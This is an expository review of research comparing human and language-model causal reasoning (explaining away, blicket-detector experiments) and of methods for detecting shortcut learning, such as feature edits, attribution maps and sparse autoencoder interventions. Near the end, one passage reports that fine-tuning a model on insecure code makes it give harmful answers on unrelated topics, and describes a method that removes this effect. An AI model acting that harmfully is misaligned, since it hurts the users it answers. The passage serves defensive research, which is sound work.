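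Knowing about a Reb bite changes the probability of a Mar bite only when the visitor has the fever. Among all visitors, 20% have a Mar bite, whether or not they also have a Reb bite. Among visitors without the fever, 1/9 of those with a Reb bite and 8/72 of those without one have a Mar bite, which is 11% in both groups.

Explaining away is weaker if the effect has other causes. Suppose another infection, unrelated to the bites, also gives the fever to a quarter of visitors. Among visitors with the fever, the probability of a Mar bite is then 24.5% for those with a Reb bite and 38.5% for those without one. The gap is 14 percentage points, compared with 73 when only the two bites cause the fever.

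### How people answer

In 2017, the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published an experiment in which 48 undergraduates answered 11 causal questions. In one version, the students read that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these conditions was, given information about the others. Other versions were about economics or the weather. The researchers also varied the claims, which made it harder to answer from prior knowledge. For example, some students read that high urbanisation causes low mobility.

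The students' answers departed from the probability rules in two ways. First, they explained away only weakly. When the effect was present, they rated a cause about 10 points more likely if the other cause was absent than if it was present. Second, they treated the independent causes as related, rating one as more likely when the other was present even with no information about the effect.

One theory that accounts for both departures is that people start by imagining a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change it in small random steps and judge from the situations they pass through. This gives the correct probabilities with enough steps, but someone who takes only a few stays close to the starting point, where the causes are all present or all absent. Cruz and colleagues add that people may explain away less when they assume that the causes strengthen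 each other, or when the correct change in probability is too small to seem meaningful.

### Four early language models

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* The rank correlation with the students' answers was lowest for GPT-3.5 (0.39) and highest for Gemini (0.76). GPT-3.5 treated the independent causes as even more strongly related than the students did. The other three models put the probability of one cause at about 50% whether or not the other was present.

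None of the four models showed the full pattern of explaining away. Gemini lowered its estimate of one cause when the other was present but hardly raised it when the other was absent. GPT-4o and Claude raised their estimates strongly when the other cause was absent, but Claude did not lower its estimate when the other was present.

When the researchers fitted the theory of random steps to the answers, the students seemed to take about four steps, while the language models' answers corresponded to between 26 and 44. The theory fitted the three stronger language models' answers no better than an ordinary causal model did, so the human tendency to group things together had little influence on those answers.

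The students answered on a slider that started at 50, which may have made their answers look more cautious than their beliefs were. Their average answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. A pull towards the middle would make explaining away look weaker, but it would not make independent causes look related, because it only shrinks differences between answers.

### Stated rules and unmentioned causes

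Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They summarised each model's answers, and the students', with the equation

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause produces the effect, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either of them. In the first mosquito example, both strengths are 0.5 and b is 0. The average of the two strengths, minus b, measures how closely someone keeps to the stated causes. It is 1 for someone who assumes that each stated cause always produces the effect and that nothing else produces it.

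Most models scored higher on this measure than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1. The students seemed to consider the stated causes less reliable and to allow for unstated ones.

Most models also lacked the two human biases. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a shorter analysis of the same tasks, reports that 27 of 30 model versions explained away to some extent and 24 did so more than the students. Eight treated the independent causes as related when they had to answer immediately.

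The puzzles give no probabilities, so no single number is correct. They also don't specify whether to consider other causes, and someone who does should explain away less, as the mosquito example shows. It is therefore too simple to conclude that the models were right and the students wrong.

However, allowing for other causes of the effect probably justifies only part of the students' weak explaining away. The average parameters that Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted to the students' answers imply that the students expected the effect 23% of the time with neither stated cause, 71% with one and 95% with both. If each cause is present 53% of the time, as the same fit suggests, the gap in explaining away should be about 18 points, but the students' gap was about 10. This is a rough check because it uses averages over 48 people. Allowing for other causes also gives no reason to treat the two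 stated causes as related.

### Nonsense words and irrelevant text

Dettki, Wu and Rehder also tested whether the models' reasoning depended on familiar wording. In an abstract version, they replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They also added irrelevant text to some puzzles, either meaningless filler or sentences from one of the other stories. Each model answered every version twice, once immediately and once after an instruction to think step by step.

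Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost the same way under all eight combinations of these conditions. The reasoning of smaller and older models changed much more. Irrelevant text made many models explain away less. It also led more of them to treat the independent causes as related, although still less than the students had with the original puzzles. The causal equation fitted the models' answers worst when the puzzles were both abstract and padded with irrelevant text.

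Thinking step by step restored most of the lost explaining away. It helped weak models most. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' rose from 0.34 to 0.85, about the level that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without it. A few models got slightly worse. GPT-4o explained away a little less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku treated the independent causes as more closely related. (A higher correlation with the students does not necessarily mean better reasoning, since the students' answers were biased.)

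Nobody gave the abstract or padded puzzles to people, so we don't know whether people would have coped better than the weaker models.

### Finding the causes by experiment

Psychologists introduced the blicket detector, a test of causal learning, in 2000. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine at once. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and, in some versions, which rule applies.

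Young children are better than adults at one version of this task. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes an experiment in which some people first saw that single blocks worked the machine (the "any" rule), and others saw that only a combination did (the "all" rule). Everyone then saw new blocks produce results that fitted either rule. Children and adults did equally well after evidence for the "any" rule. After evidence for the "all" rule, children were much better at choosing the right combination, while adults tended to go back to single blocks. Low-income families in Peru and the United States showed the same pattern.

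GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues repeated this experiment with language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). Most of the models, like the adults, favoured the "any" rule even after evidence for the other rule.

The researchers also let models run their own tests in a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. With four objects there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses, compared with 512 for eight objects. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always chose the test with the highest expected information gain, and it found the blickets every time under both rules.

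Poor testing caused only some of the models' errors. They answered better when they received the program's test results, but even then only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score under the "all" rule. GPT-4o still did worse under that rule than under the other.

### Is the "all" rule harder?

Whether the "all" rule takes longer to discover depends on where the learner starts. Suppose we know that two of the objects A, B and C are blickets, and we try A alone, then B alone. Under the "any" rule, these two tests identify the blickets, because every pair includes A or B. If only A lights the machine, for example, the blickets are A and C. Under the "all" rule, neither object lights the machine. We then know the rule but need one or two more tests to find the pair.

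Starting with pairs reverses the advantage. Under the "all" rule, trying A with B and then A with C is enough to identify the blickets. Under the "any" rule, both pairs light the machine, and we need one or two more tests. This symmetry holds for any number of objects because, for the same blickets, testing one group under the "any" rule always gives the opposite result to testing the rest under the "all" rule.

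The "all" rule is therefore not inherently harder, but it is harder for a learner who starts with one object at a time. This habit may work well if one cause is usually enough in daily life, much as people's preference for shape works for most everyday objects.

Children seem to explore more evenly across the two rules than language models do. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children averaged 12.45 actions under the "all" rule and 12.39 under the "any" rule. The language models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested generally tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the "any" rule.

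GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They had the model suggest hypotheses about the machine, removed duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then chose tests that would eliminate as many of these hypotheses as possible, discarded the hypotheses that the results ruled out, and repeated the process. When the initial list was long enough, the model did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule. Removing duplicates helps because a hypothesis the model suggests often then gets no more weight than one it suggests rarely.

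### Adults who run their own tests

Adults also do better when they can experiment. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 102 adults and six language models a machine with four objects and let them choose their own tests. The table shows how often they identified both the rule and the exact set of working objects.

| Learner | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
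| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 succeeded more often than the adults under both rules, although its 24 trials per rule covered only six different arrangements, each repeated four times. The other models did worse than the adults under the "all" rule. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the best human participants under that rule. That comparison is unfair because they defined the best participants as those with perfect scores, which no model could beat. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence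 about the best models of late 2026.

Some adults probably stopped testing too soon. Under the "all" rule, adults averaged 9.6 tests overall, but those who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed must have averaged about six. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials, so it was about as thorough as the successful adults.

Under the "all" rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests. A third group chose tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that learners need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. The third group may also have scored low because the mismatched results confused them.

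Learners may also choose tests that fit what they already believe. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket machine to measure this habit in language models. For 45 turns, the model alternates between guessing the rule and running a test. The researchers compare the number of tests that conflict with its guesses to the number that agree with them.

### Do models only repeat causal talk?

Critics have called language models "causal parrots", meaning that they repeat what people have written about causes but can't reason about them. Early results made this plausible. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that causal reasoning was the weakest area for LaMDA, an early Google language model, which did badly on blicket tasks. The paper suggests that learning to reason about causes may require exploring the real world, not just language. GPT-5's results are strong evidence against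 this, at least for machines described in text.

Finding the answer in training text, the simplest version of the objection, cannot explain GPT-5's success, because the objects that activate the machine change from trial to trial. It also cannot explain how Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about random strings, since no text describes what "u8jzPde0Ig" causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder also found no significant differences between the models' answers to the economics, sociology and weather puzzles, which would be surprising if the models were recalling facts about those subjects.

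A language model can fail to answer questions about a causal statement even if the statement was in its training data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested how well small open models classify the causal relations in scientific sentences. It compared sentences it treats as memorised with paraphrases of them and found no sign that memorisation helped. The weakest models gave almost equal probability to each of the four possible answers, even for the sentences treated as memorised.

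A more serious version of the objection is that models have learned standard ways to solve familiar puzzles. Textbooks cover explaining away, and psychologists have written about blickets for more than 25 years. Still, someone who learns a rule from a textbook and applies it correctly to new variables is reasoning, even if they could not have invented the rule.

The difficulty comes when no familiar rule fits. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that no system had shown it could revise its set of hypotheses when that set proved inadequate. GPT-5's success does not settle whether it can do this, because both rules were standard. A machine that lights up only for an odd number of blickets would be a better test.

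Familiar content can also make reasoning easier. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with tasks that have the same structure but invented facts. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower with the invented facts. The models seldom gave the real-world answer by mistake, so simple copying does not explain most of the errors. These tasks test general reasoning from a document, so the result may not apply to causal puzzles.

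Solving these puzzles also doesn't show that a model has avoided learning spurious correlations in its own training. A model could reason correctly about mosquitoes and still search the web unnecessarily because a maths problem has a particular tag.

### People as the standard

People's answers to these puzzles are a poor standard for judging models' causal reasoning, although researchers often use human judgements that way. The students treated independent causes as related, and a third of the adults who ran their own tests failed under the "all" rule. The best models made these mistakes less often.

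People may have an advantage when a description leaves out important causes. Suppose a visitor to the island has the fever but no Reb bite. Someone who assumes that only Reb and Mar cause the fever will be certain that the visitor has a Mar bite. If the other infection also gives the fever to a quarter of visitors, that conclusion will be wrong for about 62% of such visitors. Hospital records have similar gaps. For example, the pneumonia data did not record how intensively doctors treated patients with asthma.

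It isn't clear whether people allow for missing causes by the right amount, because Rehder and Waldmann's questions had no correct numerical answers. The models may have kept to the stated causes only because nobody told them there might be others. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving people and models the same puzzle twice, the second time telling them that other causes exist and how often those causes produce the effect. The correct change in each answer would then be easy to calculate.

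## Tests that tell causal learning from shortcuts

A language model that solves a puzzle about mosquito bites may still rely on a shortcut in other work, so researchers also need to test its predictions. They can change the data, edit an input, retrain the model, score its features or examine its internal activity. Nearly all of these tests show only whether a model relies on a feature, not whether the feature causes the outcome.

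### Data in which the correlation fails

A researcher who suspects that a model relies on a particular correlation can test it on data in which that correlation is weaker or reversed. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made one version of the data with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC.

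| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell by 0.13 when it stopped predicting the animal. Harder pictures don't explain the drop, because the networks in the second row scored 0.89 on the same new pictures. Real-world tests often lack such a comparison. When a model is tested at a new hospital, for example, sicker patients or older scanners could lower its accuracy even if it uses no shortcut.

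Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, also measure reliance on a shortcut by the drop in accuracy, but they generate the data themselves. One yes-or-no variable, A, influences another, B, and both affect the measurements from which a network must predict A. In some of the data they set B independently of A, so a network that uses traces of B to predict A becomes less accurate there. Larger networks relied less on the shortcut when the true rule was complicated but learnable, but more when noise made perfect accuracy impossible, especially if few training examples broke the correlation. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs this test.

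Passing a test that changes some correlations rules out reliance on those correlations, but not on others. OODSelect can search for examples on which the models that usually perform better perform worse, but someone still has to work out what those examples have in common.

### Editing one feature

A researcher can change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the prediction changes, all without collecting new data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a score. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image in the pre-puberty group. They then added the tag to untagged images that the network had placed in other age groups. The score is the fraction of these images that moved to the pre-puberty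 group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue they tested.

This is good evidence because the edit intervenes on the model's input. It still needs a control. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches between X-rays to check that the left-right markers mattered more than those patches. Cue-conflict images are also edits, but the style transfer used to make them changes the background along with the object.

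An edit that doesn't change the prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray has either a metal token from one hospital or the contrast typical of that hospital's scanner. Removing only the token makes no difference if the contrast remains. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for tests that remove features one at a time. Such a test would wrongly classify whichever of the two features it removed first as useless. Removing both together would reveal the shortcut.

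Edits can also create impossible inputs, such as a pregnant 85-year-old, and a model's response to those is a poor guide to its predictions for real patients. Changing a blood pressure reading in a record shows how the model's risk estimate changes, but not what would happen if the patient's blood pressure rose.

### Removing a feature and retraining

A third test is to remove a feature from the training data, train a new model and compare its accuracy with the original's. This measures whether the feature adds information that the other features lack, but it does not show which features the original model used. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses one feature when another would work just as well. If the first feature is removed, a new model learns to use the second and is equally accurate, so the test wrongly suggests that the original model did not rely on the first.

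The test can also rank an effect above a cause. In the earlier example with a cause X and a symptom S, the best rule using both has an error of 0.5. Without S, the error rises to 1. Without X, the best rule is Y = 2S/3, and the error rises only to 0.67, so the test ranks the symptom as more important than the cause. This ranking is correct for prediction in the training domain, but it would badly mislead someone looking for a treatment.

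### Scoring each feature's contribution

Feature-contribution scores are popular because they don't require the user to suspect anything in advance. The user enters a photograph and gets a map showing how much each part contributed to the prediction. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Zhou and colleagues use a version with only two players, the watermark and the rest of the picture, and divide the model's accuracy between them. Suppose a model has these accuracies when it can use only some of the information:

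| Available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Rest of the picture | 70% |
| Watermark | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. The rest of the picture adds 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the 50 points by which the model beats guessing, and the watermark accounts for 80% of them. SHAP usually divides up the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction instead, and it has to approximate the values when there are many features.

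The calculation uses only the model's output, so the scores describe the model, not the world. If a patient has an average value of X, which is 0, and a symptom S of 2, the rule (X + S)/2 predicts an illness of severity 1. The scores attribute that whole prediction to the symptom. This correctly describes the rule, but relieving the symptom would not cure the illness.

Correlated features make the scores ambiguous. Suppose a dataset contains the same blood pressure reading twice, as A and B. The rules "use A", "use B" and "average the two" make identical predictions on every patient, but their scores can differ. Even for a model that uses only A, the scores depend on how the method hides a feature. If it replaces A with values from random patients, A gets all the credit. If it replaces A with values typical of patients with the same B, then hiding A changes nothing while B is visible, and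 each feature gets half. Both answers are defensible, but only the first shows which column the model uses.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that feature-attribution scores from a broad class of methods do not even reliably show how a prediction would respond to a change in a feature. Suppose a model predicts a high risk for both very low and very high blood pressure. A patient with very low pressure gets a positive score for it because the predicted risk is above average, yet raising it toward normal would reduce the prediction. A feature that the model uses can also get a score of zero, if the patient's reading happens to give an average risk.

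### Do the scores expose planted shortcuts?

Researchers usually don't know which shortcuts a model has learned, so they can't check whether its feature-importance scores are right. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training networks on a task that required a shortcut. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing about the bird predicted its label. Then they altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. Any network that did much better than chance had to be using the alteration.

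Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all of the score should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but put only 69% of the score there on average. The region covered an average of 40% of the picture, so spreading the score at random would have put 40% there. The methods were often better at revealing a watermark's presence than its absence, even though both were equally informative.

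The result was worse for text. Many language networks have an attention mechanism that gives each word a weight, which people sometimes interpret as the word's importance. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got 8.6% of the attention, little more than if every word had been weighted equally.

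Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the scores also raise false alarms. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the hospital tag, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, four scoring methods got 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, but still got 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not. On photographs of dogs, one method matched the ideal map slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

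They also had 200 people rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had not been warned about it, the median rating was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among participants who knew which cues to look for, the median fell to 2 with only one kind of explanation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. It therefore only works for someone who already suspects a particular shortcut.

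The most damaging evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who used five methods to score how important each part of a picture was to their cat and dog networks. One was a version of the method that famously exposed a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and the maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter. The horse example is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because the map might have shown the watermark even if the network hadn't relied on it.

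Some newer methods do better on planted shortcuts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction to regions of the training images. When more of the training dogs had a patch, the network misclassified more ships with the patch, and more of the highlighted area fell within the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores named concepts instead of pixels. Its scores for the real concepts fell as networks came to rely on a planted shortcut, and in two datasets the scores correlated with accuracy on clean images at 0.85 and 0.82. None of the three versions of a rival method tracked this reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks blocks of the image by importance and compares the rankings across whole datasets and several models, which is less subjective than inspecting maps one at a time.

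Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is still much harder. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may reveal one. It bases this on how explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut. Someone with only one model cannot make that comparison.

### Reading internal activity and changing it

A probe can read a quantity from a network's internal activity even if the network does not use it to make predictions, as with the energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network. Similarly, without using probes, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the features their networks learned for A and B were strongly related whenever a network relied on the shortcut, but sometimes when it did not.

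A probe can also miss information. A simple linear probe cannot read the exclusive-or of two numbers, even when both numbers are plainly there.

Changing the activity tests whether the network uses it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of an internal quantity a on an output m as

effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x),

where x is the input and a′ is a new value, often taken from a different input. For example, x could be "The teacher" and m the model's preference for "are" over "is" as the next word. If replacing a with its value for "The teachers" changes m from −3 to 1, the effect is 4, so a helps the model to choose the verb. Testing every quantity this way would take too long in a large network, so researchers often estimate the effects from the slope of m.

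Single units in a network are poor targets because each typically responds to several unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite the activity **x** as a sum of many possible features:

**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error.

Each **v** is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of one feature, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the error and penalises the total strength, so most features are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as female names. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activity has dimensions, and the error in their autoencoders still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activity.

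### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to remove a shortcut without any data that could reveal it. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then took four steps:

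1. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
2. They read texts that strongly activated each feature, looked at the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the same data without those features.

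The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50% if the classifier ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
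| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the original classifier used gender, and that its internal activity also contained good information about profession. The training data could not show which of the two was the intended rule, so a person had to decide, and judged well. Marks and colleagues also removed the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender in the balanced data. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. Removing 55 ordinary units chosen in the same way gave a profession accuracy of 75.5%.

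The judgement was also fairly easy, since everybody knows that a nurse can be a man. In a pneumonia model, a missing blood test lowers the predicted risk because of how doctors order tests. Someone reviewing the model might not realise this, and would then leave that feature in.

### Later evidence on the method

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger Google models. The table shows profession accuracy.

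| Language model | Original | Features removed | Removed and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% |

Removing the features again made the classifier largely ignore gender, and its answers matched gender only 52% to 53% of the time. But it was still poor at recognising professions until the researchers retrained it, so the removal had probably also disrupted useful information. Simpler methods came close to the retrained results. A classifier limited to a few autoencoder features reached 90.5% and 95.0% without any estimates of causal effects.

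Yin and colleagues' own method uses a lasso regression to find the features that best predict the label, and a person then removes those related to gender. With retraining, it reached 95.1% and 96.9%. On the smaller model, it took 47 seconds before retraining, not counting the human inspection, compared with 371 seconds for the original method. The regression finds only correlations, so the evidence that the classifier uses the removed features comes from the change in its answers after the removal.

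Better autoencoders may help a little. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised ones to capture rare concepts and reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes an automatic version of the experiment in which a probe chooses the features instead of a person. Its score is

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

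By this formula, the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that this score is a bad way to compare autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On a real language model, the score sometimes fell as training continued. A high score in the automatic version is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated the concepts well. This doesn't overturn the original result, which rests on the classifier's accuracy for each group of people.

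*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the features that sparse autoencoders find. The researchers trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values, or held close to them, which should have prevented them from learning the network's real features. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in a language model. On artificial data with 3,200 true features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation. A feature with a convincing label may therefore not be a unit that the network uses. Setting it to zero is still an intervention, but it may change several things at once. Someone inspecting the features may also never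 see a rare shortcut that the autoencoder missed.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find an unknown shortcut without labels for it. They fine-tune a model once and find the single direction that accounts for most of the change in each set of weights. They then fine-tune the original model again, blocking change along those directions. The model keeps what it had already learned about the concept behind the shortcut, which may be useful, but does not come to depend on that concept more.

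One of their tests fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, which is known to also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their method eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of what the model had learned about the coding task. When the training data was bad medical advice, harmful answers fell to about a fifth. The method assumes that the shortcut changes the weights more than the task does. If that is wrong, the method could block the direction for the task itself, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend that someone inspect the direction before blocking it.

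### The tests compared

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | Labelled data in which the suspected correlation is weaker or reversed | Whether predictions survive that change | Other differences may lower accuracy, and both domains may share a shortcut |
| Editing one feature | A suspected feature and a realistic way to change it | Whether the model's output depends on that feature | A second cue may hide the effect, and the edit may create an unrealistic input |
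| Removing and retraining | The training data and the means to train again | Whether the feature adds information that the others lack | The new model may use a substitute |
| Contribution scores | The model and some inputs, and no suspicion in advance | Which features might be worth testing | Scores may highlight whatever stands out, and correlated features share credit arbitrarily |
| Probe | Access to internal activity and labels for the quantity | Whether simple calculations can recover the quantity | The model may not use it |
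| Changing internal activity | Access to internal activity and a way to locate the concept | Whether the output depends on that part of the activity | The change may affect other concepts, or miss copies stored elsewhere |

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

These tests are most useful in combination. For example, someone who suspects that a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays uses a shortcut, but does not know which one, could proceed as follows.

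1. **Find out how people collected the data.** List everything that differs between positive and negative cases, such as the hospital, the scanner, the ward and the person who wrote the label. Then train a simple model on those details alone, or on images with the lungs covered. If it predicts well, a shortcut is available, although the network may not be using it.
2. **Break down the errors.** Compare accuracy by hospital, scanner and patient group, then test the network at a hospital that contributed no training data. Look closely at cases that break the usual pattern, such as pneumonia patients from a hospital where pneumonia is rare.
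3. **Check the search tools before trusting them.** Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run on a model that is certain to use a known feature. Clark and colleagues' results suggest a second run, in which the same mark appears equally often in both classes. A useful tool should highlight the mark in the first model but not in the second.
4. **Use the tools that pass to suggest suspects.** Contribution scores and autoencoder features belong at this stage. Show the results to a radiologist and to someone who knows the scanners, because each will recognise different oddities.
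5. **Edit each suspect.** Add it to some images and remove it from others, make control edits of the same size elsewhere, and change suspects that occur together as a group. Someone who tests 40 harmless features at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms, so it is worth repeating any positive result on fresh images.
6. **Decide whether the feature is a problem.** Keep a non-causal feature if it improves predictions and its link to the outcome will hold wherever the hospital uses the network. If the network will influence treatment, as in the asthma case, get evidence about what the treatment does as well.
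7. **Fix the problem and test again.** Collecting cases that break the correlation is the safest remedy. Retraining the last layer on balanced data is cheaper and may be enough if the network has already learned the right features. Repeat the earlier steps afterwards, because the new model may have switched to another shortcut, and keep one hospital's data untouched for the final test.
8. **Keep checking after deployment.** Record outcomes by hospital and by month, including outcomes for a random sample of the patients that the network classified as healthy. Without that sample, nobody will learn which cases it missed.
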